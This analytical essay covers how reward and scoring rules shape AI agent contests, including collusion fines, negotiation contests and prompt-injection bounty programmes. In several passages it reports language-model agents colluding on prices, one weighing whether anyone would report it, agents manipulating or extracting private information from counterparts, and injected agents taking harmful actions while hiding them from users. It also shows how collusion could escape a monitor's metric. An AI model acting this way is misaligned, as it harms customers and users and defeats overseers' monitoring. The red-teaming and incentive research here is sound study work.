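where γ, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of reward a step later. The theorem says that adding F never changes which policy is best, whatever potentials the designer chooses. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) Apart from simple rescaling of the rewards, no other change carries this guarantee without further assumptions about the environment.

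Potential-based shaping stops an agent from gaining rewards by repeatedly filling and emptying a vending machine. If a full machine has a potential of 10, an empty one has a potential of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for filling the machine. Emptying it one step later brings a penalty of 10, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of filling, so the round trip earns nothing. If the designer instead paid a bounty of 9 for filling the machine and set no penalty for emptying it, the agent could earn 9 on every round trip.

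Over a whole game of T steps, everything in the middle cancels and the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

The agent cannot change the starting state. If the game has a fixed end, the designer also has to give every final state a potential of zero, or the extra reward will depend on how the game ends.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to several learners in 2011. Each learner's best policy then depends on what the others do, so the guarantee applies to equilibria instead. *ARMS* (2026) summarises the result as showing that potential-based shaping does not change the equilibria. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves this for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss, and shows that extra rewards of any other form may change the equilibria.

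This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single learner. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping may influence which one the learners reach. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can make a group of learners perform better or worse, depending on the scenario and the potentials.

Ordinary bounties fall outside the theorem because they pay for an act and take nothing back when the agent undoes it. An organiser would not want the theorem to apply to a fine for collusion, because the fine is meant to change which strategy is best, and potential-based shaping guarantees that the best strategy stays the same. The method can still help an entrant train an agent for a contest.

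### The task nobody measures

Even a reward that agents cannot farm may do harm by drawing effort away from something else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If effort on one task makes effort on another more difficult, a stronger reward for the measurable task reduces effort on the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

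Suppose an entrant has ten weeks to improve how an agent treats its customers and, without a bonus, would spend five weeks making its replies fair and five making them fast. The organiser can measure speed but not fairness, and adds a bonus for speed. The entrant then moves three weeks from fairness to speed. Customers get faster but less fair replies, and doubling the bonus would probably make the problem worse.

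Penalties have the same weakness. A fine for provable lies to suppliers would discourage those lies, but it would make it relatively more attractive to mislead a supplier without stating anything false, or to ignore a customer who is owed money.

### Making cooperation profitable

The Concordia Contest instead tried to make good conduct the best way to earn a high score. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, for which 25 teams submitted final agents. The organisers scored each agent on its own returns, but designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains it shared with others.

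In one scenario, workers decide whether to strike for higher wages. The strike succeeds only if enough of them join, but anyone who keeps working earns a wage in the meantime. In others, merchants haggle over fruit, friends try to agree on a pub, and two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. The agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master determines what happens. A language model then turns the outcome into a score.

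All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams competed on the code around it. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from 14 scenarios they had not seen. In some runs, copies of a team's agent made up most of the population, while in others the agent was in the minority among unfamiliar characters. An agent that cooperated only with its own copies would do badly in half of the test.

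Raw scores from different scenarios are hard to compare, so Smith and colleagues mainly ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. It converts the difference between two ratings into the higher-rated agent's chance of winning a comparison:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400)).

The agent in2ai_megamind led the first round with 1588 points, and taehun_cgcal was fourth with 1564. Under this formula, a 24-point gap gives the leader only a 53% chance of beating the fourth-placed agent, so the order among the top few meant little. The leading agents then played with one another in the final, which taehun_cgcal won with 1561 points, while in2ai_megamind came last of six with 1433, behind the organisers' baseline agent. Three other ranking methods also put taehun_cgcal first but placed in2ai_megamind fourth, so the size of its fall depends partly on the method.

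The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result in a scenario to 1 for the best. Only five agents clearly outperformed the baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

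The low scores are weak evidence that the agents were unwilling to cooperate. Participants often found that an agent said one thing and did another, and Gemma 2 sometimes produced text that had little to do with the task. Current models are far more capable and might do much better.

The team behind taehun_cgcal designed it to look for common ground while still considering its own expected profit, which is close to what the organisers wanted. But another team described the contest as zero-sum and built an agent to manipulate its opponents' reasoning. The scoring rule had no penalty for manipulation, so the organisers relied on their scenarios to make it unprofitable. Relying on scenarios spares an organiser from setting a penalty for every kind of misconduct, but it works only if every scenario rewards the right behaviour.

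### Asking the other side

Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition scored conduct more directly. One of its four criteria was the impression an agent left on the other agent, which the other agent rated after each negotiation. Curhan, one of the organisers, mentioned this criterion in his call for entries, so entrants could prepare for it.

This criterion made a great difference to one agent. It claimed more value than any other by exploiting a weakness of language models to make its opponents reveal private information, but their ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. The overall winner instead worked through its goals, its price limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and it reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations.

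| Agent | Value claimed | Counterpart's experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best at claiming value | first | 4th percentile |
| Overall winner | 93rd percentile | 97th percentile |

If first place counts as the 100th percentile and the score is a weighted average of these two criteria, the exploiting agent beats the overall winner only when value claimed has more than 93% of the weight. The organisers therefore did not need very precise weights to keep the exploiting agent from winning.

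Prizes also went to the best results on individual criteria. The University of Georgia School of Law reports that one of its students won first place for value created. Separate prizes help others learn what each design is good at, but they also let an entrant ignore the other criteria.

A language model's rating could be a poor guide to what a person would feel. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents and found a correlation of 0.54 between the ratings that people and models gave. This correlation is only moderate, so an agent could easily get high ratings from other models without getting them from people.

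The results also cannot show whether the criterion changed what entrants built, because there was no parallel contest without it. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many entrants expected a ruthless agent to do best, although the organisers had told them that the other side's impression would count. Entrants may need to see the results of a first round before they believe that a conduct score matters.

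### Scoring the reasons

dev.fun does not score its poker agents' reasons. Stair AI (2026), a company that makes software for recording agents' reasoning, did score reasons in a contest during the football World Cup. In this World Cup Agent Arena, 56 agents placed bets on the prediction market Polymarket over 39 days. The company scored them on whether their reasoning drew on the data they had, whether their bets matched their own stated probabilities, whether they beat the market's closing price, and whether they responded correctly to new information.

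According to Stair AI's press release, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities, and 24% of bets went against the outcome that the agent's own reasoning most supported. The company concludes that profit alone does not show whether an agent reasoned well. This is plausible, but Stair AI sells a way to measure reasoning, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures. All 56 agents also bet on the same matches, so a few surprising results could have affected many of them at once.

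Betting against the likelier outcome is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an agent gives team A a 60% chance of winning a knockout match. A contract that pays $1 if A wins sells for 70 cents, and the corresponding contract on team B sells for 30 cents. To the agent, the contract on A is worth 60 cents, 10 cents less than its price, and the contract on B is worth 40 cents, 10 cents more than its price. The agent should bet on B even though it expects A to win. A conduct score that penalised such bets would make the agent a worse bettor.

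Rewarding agents for consistency could also encourage them to choose a bet first and then state whatever probability justifies it. Scoring the stated probabilities against the results, as forecasting contests do, would discourage this.

### A written ban and an enforced one

The easiest way to discourage misconduct is to tell agents not to do it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with a system of fines. They tested both in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

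Two language-model agents ran competing firms that could each make two products. In the earlier experiment that the team set out to replicate, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the cheaper product differing between the firms. The price of each product was

price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2.

In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. The price is about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. The agents could not message each other, but seeing past quantities and prices and keeping notes was enough for them to settle into such a division.

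The team ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban, and enforced sanctions. The ban prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. Its text included a warning that the firms' decisions might be monitored, but firms that ignored the ban faced no consequences.

Under the sanctions, a program checked the public market data for signs of collusion, such as a firm specialising in one product. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could finally suspend it. Every round, both firms received a notice of their status and advice on how to restore it. A firm could reduce its fines by making both products again.

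The team's condition for deterrence is the penalty rule from the start of this section in different notation:

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance of a sanction, S is its expected cost, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Here the extra profit is about 356 a round. A fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it deters collusion if the chance of a fine is at least 56%.

| | No rules | Written ban | Sanctions |
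| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. It seemed to help with Grok-4 Fast, whose average collusion level fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. With 15 runs per model in each condition, both changes could be partly due to chance. The sanctions reduced collusion for all three models and for all three pairings of different models.

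This is a reason not to expect too much from adding "obey the law" to the Arena's prompt. It also fits the behaviour of Opus 4.8, which, before joining a price agreement, had considered whether anyone would report it. But the threat of a fine was not enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs with sanctions and imposed 427 fines, so many agents changed their behaviour only after a penalty, if at all.

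The comparison between the ban and the sanctions is not entirely fair. The ban was a fixed text, while under the sanctions each firm received a notice every round with its current status and advice to make both products. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also tuned the sanctions in pilot runs, although they collected new data for the main results. Repeating the experiment with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from the fines.

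A more serious problem is that the fines and the measure of success both depend on how far each firm specialises and how strongly one firm dominates each product. Firms that avoid fines by making both products therefore appear less collusive, whether or not customers are better off.

Suppose each firm makes 30 units of both products. Total output is 60 units of each, so customers pay 70, as they would if the firms had divided the market. Each firm earns 1,500, still more than in equilibrium. Yet the collusion level is 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates. The monitoring program might have caught this arrangement, because it also looked for firms whose quantities stayed close together, but the published collusion level would not have shown it. Total profit fell by 16% under the sanctions, but some of that decline came from the fines. Average prices would better show whether the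 sanctions helped customers.

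## Paying attackers for demonstrated failures

A fine deters misconduct only if somebody notices the violation. An organiser can instead pay a bounty to people who make an agent misbehave and prove that they did, rather than wait for it to misbehave. People who try to earn the bounty are called attackers, or a red team. The system they attack usually comes from a sponsor who wants to learn its weaknesses. The contests below offer no prize for resisting an attack, unlike contests where defenders also compete.

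Most of these contests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker's text leads an agent to break its instructions. The injection is indirect if the agent comes across the text while doing its work, for example on a web page or in an e-mail.

### The terms of a bounty

The security company Cato Networks offers a very simple bounty. According to TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000*, Cato will pay $10,000 to each of the first three entrants to compromise an AI workflow that its AgentSense product protects. This limits the total payout to $30,000, but an attacker who finds a fourth weakness has no financial reason to report it.

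Attackers also risk finishing too late to be paid. Someone who expects a 10% chance of finishing in the first three should value the bounty at $1,000, and will not try if the work costs more than that. If nobody claims the bounty, AgentSense may be strong, or few capable people may have tried.

The sponsor also has to define a failure, which is hard because a language model can respond differently to the same text. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who needs only one success has a 64% chance of getting it within 20 tries. If the attack has to work in at least five of ten reruns, the chance is below one in ten thousand. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* takes the stricter approach to prompt injection and asks for text that can "reliably" hijack a victim's agent. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, gives attackers a weaker incentive to be reliable.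 It doesn't penalise failed attempts, but a higher success rate breaks ties.

Someone has to judge the evidence that attackers submit. OpenAI's teams assess the reports it receives, so the company decides which criticisms of its products earn money. It has good reason to want to hear about failures, but attackers may trust an outside judge more.

If ten attackers find the same failure, the sponsor can pay the first or all ten. Paying only the first buys more distinct failures for the same money, but attackers then risk spending weeks on a target that someone else breaks first. Paying all ten costs more but shows the sponsor how easy the failure is to find.

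### How Gray Swan divided $171,800

The 2025 challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, combined several of these payment methods. Attackers tried to make agents do specific forbidden things, such as revealing a patient's records. New target behaviours and models arrived in four weekly waves. Gray Swan divided the money as follows, calling each accepted success a break:

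| Component | Total | How an attacker earned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank prizes | $86,000 | Achieve one of the highest numbers of breaks, in a wave or overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Achieve any break that counts, for an equal share |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | Be the first to break all of a wave's behaviours on one model, for $300 |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | Be among the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused, for $500 |
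| Newcomers | $5,000 | Be among the first 50 new users to achieve a break, for $100 |

About three quarters of the money went to rank prizes and shared pools, which rewarded attackers for the number of breaks they found. The rank prizes went to the top 40 attackers in each of the first two waves, the top 60 in the third and the top 100 overall, so people well below first place could still gain from another break.

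The competition had three shared pools of $15,000 each. In Gray Swan's example, 3,000 breaks share one pool and each earns $5. Only the first 15,000 breaks counted, so if that limit applied to each pool, a break could never earn less than $1. A shared pool fixes the sponsor's costs in advance, but the pay for each break falls as more people succeed. Gray Swan paid attackers only once their total winnings reached $100, which takes 20 breaks at $5 each or 100 at $1. Smaller amounts carried over to later competitions, which gave people a reason to return.

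The first-break bounties rewarded speed and completeness. If a wave had nine behaviours, the $300 bounty went only to the first person to break all nine on the same model. At $5 a break, that person would earn $345 and the second person to finish would earn $45. An attacker who had fallen behind on one model therefore did better to move to a model that nobody had finished.

Gray Swan credited each person only once for each combination of model and behaviour. A second way of producing the same failure earned nothing, so attackers had reason to try more targets. Someone who got the same attack to work on ten other models could earn another $50 at $5 a break, probably with less work than inventing a second attack.

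Gray Swan tells potential customers that its participants "are incentivized to find what's new, not re-run what's known". The 2025 rules only partly fit that claim, because the hundredth person to break an agent earned the same share of the pool as the first. The over-refusal prizes did require each attacker's findings to be meaningfully different from one another. These prizes also addressed a general weakness of bounties, that a model can avoid most breaks by refusing nearly everything.

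A later contest, Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning*, had no shared pool. It offered $15,000 to the top 20 attackers in two waves and $5,000 for first breaks, so an attacker in 21st place could do plenty of useful work and earn nothing.

### Judging and results

In the 2025 challenge, AI judges gave attackers immediate verdicts, which attackers could appeal to human experts at UK AISI and its American counterpart. Immediate verdicts help people improve their attacks, but appeals correct only wrongly rejected attacks, because attackers have no reason to appeal a verdict that earns them money.

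Suppose attackers make 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are genuine breaks, and the AI judges get 5% of each kind wrong. They accept 95 genuine breaks and 45 false ones. If appeals rescue the other five genuine breaks, the contest records 145 breaks, and 31% of them are false. To find those, the organiser has to check a sample of accepted submissions as well as the appeals. (Attackers may also try to fool the judges deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

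*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attack attempts and achieved more than 62,000 breaks. All 22 models failed on every behaviour that attackers tried to elicit from them. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

Overall, attackers succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts. The rate per attempt is lower because an attacker could make several attempts in one session. Comparing one contest's rate per session with another's rate per attempt could therefore suggest a difference that does not exist.

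The prize money averaged less than $3 per break and about $86 per participant, for an average of 900 attempts each. The highest total winnings on a list Gray Swan published in 2025 were $10,870. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who started breaking models for fun and earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year. The 2025 challenge also offered its top ten attackers fast-tracked job interviews. Pay this low suggests that curiosity, reputation and career prospects motivate much of the effort, so the money may affect which targets attackers choose more than whether they take part.

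In late 2025 Gray Swan ran another contest, on indirect prompt injection, with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 people on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply kept the user from noticing. In most scenarios a program checked the action, and a language model then judged the reply.

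This definition had a large effect on the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so its official failure rate was 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, and its official failure rate was 0.5%. Gemini failed 17 times as often as Opus under the contest's definition, but the ratio would have been about eight if every harmful action had counted.

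### Paying more for harder targets

Paying the same amount for every break draws attackers to weak systems. At $5 a break, an attempt on a model that fails 8.5% of the time earns 42.5 cents on average, while an attempt on one that fails 0.5% of the time earns 2.5 cents. The sponsor would have to pay $85 per break of the stronger model to make the two equally attractive. Hiding the models' names, as Gray Swan does, only delays the problem, because attackers soon notice which models are easy to break.

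Microsoft dealt with this in LLMail-Inject, a contest that opened in December 2024 and asked teams to hijack a simulated e-mail assistant. The contest had 40 levels, each a different combination of scenario, model and defence. If i other teams had already solved a level and n teams solved it in total, a team's score for that level was

score = max(30,000, 40,000 × 0.95ⁱ) × 0.85ⁿ.

The part in brackets rewards speed. The factor 0.85ⁿ lowers everybody's score each time another team succeeds, so easy levels end up worth little.

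| Teams that solve the level | Score of the first team | Score of the last team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| 5 | 17,748 | 14,456 |
| 10 | 7,875 | 5,906 |

A team gains much less from solving a level first than from solving one that other teams cannot. The eleventh team to solve a level gets 5,020 points, about a seventh of what a sole solver gets. For the same amount of work, a team should therefore choose an unsolved level over one that ten teams have already solved, even if its chance of success is only a fifth as high, provided it doesn't expect other teams to solve that level later.

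Under the formula, a team that solves a level also takes 15% off the score of every team that solved it earlier, so it can gain on the leader by solving levels the leader has already solved as well as new ones. Microsoft paid only the top four teams, between $1,000 and $4,000 each, so a team in fifth place earned nothing even if it solved a level that nobody else could.

### Falling returns

Software companies have paid bounties for security bugs for much longer than AI companies have paid people to find misbehaviour in their agents. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that a researcher's chance of finding another bug falls quickly as the easy ones disappear, and that companies can hardly raise their rewards fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to switch to newly launched bounty programmes, where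 easy bugs remain.

An agent contest can slow this decline in two ways. The credit rule applies to each person separately, so an attacker can still earn credit for a failure that others have already found. New scenarios also add easy targets, which is a practical reason to release some every week.

A contest can keep producing breaks at a steady rate while its sponsors learn less and less from each one. In the 2025 injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that breaks rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign of a slowdown. This need not contradict the bug-bounty research, because it measures how often attacks worked, not how many different weaknesses people found. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so two attacks that differed by one word counted twice. They later found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, that worked across 21 scenarios and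 nine models.

The signs of falling returns are clearer over a longer period. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, attackers broke the weakest models within minutes and usually broke even the strongest within about a day. Models have since become more robust, and attacking them takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it engaged.

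Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with IPI Black, a $300,000 contest that offered more than seven times as much as the injection contest a year earlier. Breaks may have become harder to find, but richer sponsors and a more ambitious contest could also explain the increase. Gray Swan has also added beginner challenges and training certificates. If attackers are becoming scarce, training new ones may be a better investment than raising prizes, which mostly draws existing attackers away from other contests.

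### Rewarding a better attack

Scoring attackers by the number of breaks gives a trivial failure the same weight as an alarming one. In OpenAI's 2025 Kaggle contest, a panel instead judged entrants' written reports, so one careful report could be worth more than many quick breaks. Entrants looked for behaviours such as deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) in gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download this model, so other researchers can repeat the tests on their own copy.

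A panel of judges can reward severity, originality and good evidence, which a count of successful attacks doesn't measure. But panels work slowly, so entrants get no immediate feedback. Judges also have to compare very different failures, such as a rare but dangerous deception and a harmless trick that works every time. Attackers will also spend time on presentation, which is useful up to a point because a sponsor needs to understand a failure before fixing it.

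Other organisers have rewarded brevity. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest in making models ignore their instructions, favoured short prompts in its scoring. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike opened a $100,000 contest in which players win points for solving puzzles and can repeat each puzzle to improve their score. They lose points for the tokens (words or parts of words) in their prompts, according to IT之家's *CrowdStrike 推出国际 AI 安全挑战赛*.

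Suppose a puzzle is worth 1,000 points and each token used deducts one point. A player who solves it with 400 tokens scores 600, and can gain another 300 by cutting the prompt to 100 tokens. Finding a second, unrelated weakness in the same agent gains nothing. Short attacks cost less to run and may be easier to study, and the rule makes for a good game. But criminals have little reason to care about length, so the winning prompts are likely to be a poor sample of the attacks an agent would face in use.

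### Comparing the models

The number of breaks a model suffers is

breaks = attempts × success rate per attempt.

If a sponsor doubles the bounty for breaking its model, attackers will probably make more attempts, try harder and succeed more often, even though the model is no weaker. A high number of successful attacks can therefore mean a vulnerable model, a generous bounty or both.

In the 2025 injection contest, attackers made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. The models' failure rates imply roughly 1,670 breaks for Gemini and 60 for Opus, a ratio of 28 to 1. Dividing by attempts gives a fairer ratio of 17 to 1, but this still assumes that the attempts on both models were equally good. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, which makes that assumption more plausible, but a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

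OpenAI's o3 joined the earlier challenge late, which Zou and colleagues warn may have inflated its failure rate. By then attackers had practised on other models and could start with attacks that already worked.

Models may also have had different tasks or settings. Three of the 13 models in the injection contest could not process images, so they were not tested on the scenarios where an agent operates a computer by looking at its screen. Gemini failed 16.2% of the time in those scenarios, nearly double its rate with ordinary software tools. It would still have had the highest failure rate without those scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models but not for Gemini and two others.

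Running the same attacks on every model removes the differences in effort. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model during the contest:

| Model | Failure rate in the contest | Failure rate on the fixed set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |

Opus remained the most robust, but Gemini was no longer the weakest. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL failed on 53% of the attacks and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier on 51%. The rates on the fixed set are higher because the organisers had already discarded the attacks that never worked.

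Results on a fixed set also depend on which models the attacks first worked against. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus, while those that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. Most of the set came from successful attacks on weak models, and only 44 attacks came from Opus. A set with more attacks from strong models would have made the other strong models look worse. Companies can also train their models to resist known attacks, so an old set gradually becomes a test of whether they have done so.

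A good comparison would assign attackers to models at random, pay the same for a break on any model, and give every model the same tasks, settings and number of attempts. It would also repeat each successful attack, since the organisers of the injection contest found that many did not work a second time. The most useful result might be the number of attempts a competent attacker needs for the first reliable break. That is a better measure of how hard a model is to attack than the total number of breaks, which rises for as long as the sponsor keeps paying.

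Comparing results over time is even harder. For the 2025 injection contest, the organisers asked companies to turn off the extra filters that normally surround their models. The public contests of 2026 used models with safeguards in place. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from IPI Black's co-sponsor Reflection AI, describes IPI Black as a test of production agent systems. A lower attack success rate there could come from better models, better filters, harder scenarios or a different group of attackers. To measure how much the models themselves had improved, Gray Swan would have to include some of the 2025 models in the new contest, with the same filters and bounties as the rest.

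## Scoring builders and attackers in the same competition

Gray Swan's entrants attacked models that sponsors supplied, and nobody could win a prize for making a model harder to attack. In other contests, entrants also build or repair the targets, so the organiser has to decide how much a system's usefulness and security should each count towards the score.

An agent that refuses every request is the best entry if only security counts, and builders have no reason to spend time on security if only usefulness counts. An organiser can add the two scores, multiply them, or require a minimum usefulness and then rank on security alone. The table applies these rules to four invented agents. Usefulness is the share of harmless requests an agent handles properly, security is the share of attacks it resists, and the minimum usefulness is 70%.

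| Agent | Usefulness | Security | Sum | Product | Security, if useful enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0% | out |
| Mediocre | 50% | 45% | 95 | 23% | out |
| Barely useful | 70% | 78% | 148 | 55% | 78 |
| Careful | 80% | 70% | 150 | 56% | 70 |

The agent that refuses everything beats the mediocre agent if the organiser adds the scores. The careful agent wins whether the organiser adds or multiplies the scores, but it loses to the barely useful agent under the minimum standard, because usefulness above 70% earns nothing extra.

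### Adding the scores, with a round for repairs

In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe a programming contest that adds points for usefulness and subtracts them for bugs. They ran it three times in 2015 with 116 teams. People wrote the programs, but the same scoring could apply to AI agents.

The contest had three rounds of about two weeks each. Builders first wrote a program to a published specification, such as a tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system. Attackers then studied the source code and submitted test cases that exposed bugs. In the last round, builders repaired their programs.

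A builder earned M points for each required test its program passed and M/2 for each optional one. For each test of speed or storage space, where lower results are better, it earned

M × (worst − v) ÷ (worst − best),

where v is the builder's own result and the other two terms are the worst and best results in the contest. The builder then lost M/2 for each ordinary bug, M for each crash caused by a memory error, and 2M for each security failure.

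Let M be 100. If the slowest program takes 5 seconds and the fastest takes 1, a program that takes 3 seconds earns 50 points. An optional feature also earns 50. A builder should add that feature only if the chance that it leads attackers to a new security failure is below 25%, because the failure would lose the builder 200 points. An earlier contest counted a security failure only twice as much as an ordinary bug, which would raise this threshold to 50%. Ruef and colleagues report better outcomes after changing the ratio to four to one, though they acknowledge that the ideal ratio is unknown.

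The results show a similar trade-off. Teams that wrote in C or C++ tended to score higher before the attacks, but attackers were more likely to find security flaws in their programs. Memory errors accounted for almost all of this difference. Teams chose their own languages, so other differences between the teams could also have affected the results.

The points a builder lost for a bug went to the attackers who found it, split equally if several teams found the same one. A security failure worth 200 points earned a single finder all 200, while four finders received 50 each. Attackers could submit only a limited number of test cases against each program, which encouraged them to look at many programs.

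Several test cases often expose the same bug, and software cannot reliably recognise this. The repair round gave builders a reason to show which test cases shared a bug. Suppose attackers submit five test cases for ordinary bugs, and the builder loses 250 points. If one repair makes the program pass all five, they count as a single bug and the builder loses only 50. A builder might try to present a complete rewrite as one repair, so the organisers checked that each repair corrected only one mistake.

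In the spring contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and a program rejected 15,314 of them. Builders resolved 2,252 of the rest with 375 repairs, and the organisers rejected only 30 of those repairs. One full-time person and two helpers could run the contest.

But builders left more than 7,000 accepted test cases unresolved. Ruef and colleagues noticed that teams with no chance of a prize sometimes skipped the repair round. Any duplicates among those teams' bugs still counted separately, so attackers who had concentrated on them probably received too many points. Ruef and colleagues suggest paying every builder according to its final score, which would give even weak teams a reason to make repairs.

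### When a patch lowers the score

In August 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven automated systems defended their own copies of a set of programs and attacked their rivals' copies. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final lasted 96 rounds and the systems competed for nearly $4 million.

In each round, a system's score for each program was

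score = availability × security × evaluation × 100.

*Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017) explains the three factors. Availability measures whether the program still works properly and at normal speed, security measures whether it withstands rivals' attacks, and evaluation measures whether the system can prove flaws in rivals' programs. A system that protects a program by switching it off gets zero for availability, and so zero overall.

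Even this short formula was hard to find. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll reports that the event's broadcast showed two contradictory versions, and that the printed formula appeared in a brochure but not in the rules. The finalists may have known more than the public, but if they had not seen the formula, it could not have guided them.

Because the factors multiply, repairing a known flaw can lower a team's score. Let A be the program's availability without the patch and A′ its availability with it. Let S be the security factor in a round without a successful attack, s the lower value in a round with one, and q the chance of such an attack in each round. If the patch works and the evaluation factor stays the same, the average scores are proportional to

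leaving the flaw: A × (S − q(S − s))

patching it: A′ × S

So patching lowers the score when

A′ ÷ A < 1 − q × (1 − s ÷ S).

For example, suppose a successful attack halves the security factor and rivals succeed in 20% of rounds. The right-hand side is then 0.9, so a patch that reduces the program's availability by more than 10% isn't worth installing. If rivals succeed in only 2% of rounds, the limit is 1%.

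Installation can also be expensive. If it takes the program offline for one round, even a perfect patch pays for itself only when the number of rounds left is greater than

1 ÷ (q × (1 − s ÷ S)).

That is 10 rounds if attacks succeed 20% of the time, but 100 rounds, more than the whole final has, if they succeed 2% of the time. A team that finds an obscure flaw in its own program may therefore do best not to fix it.

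*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor that ran a simulation and concluded that an entry which neither attacked nor patched anything would have finished third. If that is correct, most finalists would have done better by doing nothing. Possible reasons include patches that lost points and system failures. Even the winning system, Mayhem, scored zero in a number of later rounds because of a failure, according to techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*.

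DARPA wanted to encourage automatic patching, but its formula sometimes gave teams a good reason not to patch. The simulation does not prove that the formula was wrong, because someone who runs an important service might reasonably prefer a small risk of attack to an automatic patch that slows the service down.

Multiplying the factors also makes the reward for attacking depend on defence. A successful attack that raises the evaluation factor by 10% raises the team's score for that program by 10%, so it adds twice as many points for a team with full availability as for an otherwise identical team with half. A team that attacked others but neglected its own programs would therefore gain little.

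### A minimum standard of usefulness

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, that used the third rule from the opening table. Builders had to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions. They could add their own instructions and filters that changed the model's replies.

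Before the attacks began, the organisers tested every defended model on questions from two standard question sets. Builders could practise on similar questions but did not see the final ones. The organisers also inspected the defences and held test conversations, so that a builder could not pass by preparing only for the questions. Teams submitted 72 defences and the organisers accepted 44.

The organisers then ranked the accepted defences by how many teams extracted the secret. Once a defence had passed the check, making it more useful did not improve its rank. Suppose a stricter filter would stop another 3% of attacks but make the model refuse another 5% of harmless requests. The builder would have an incentive to use it as long as the model still passed the check.

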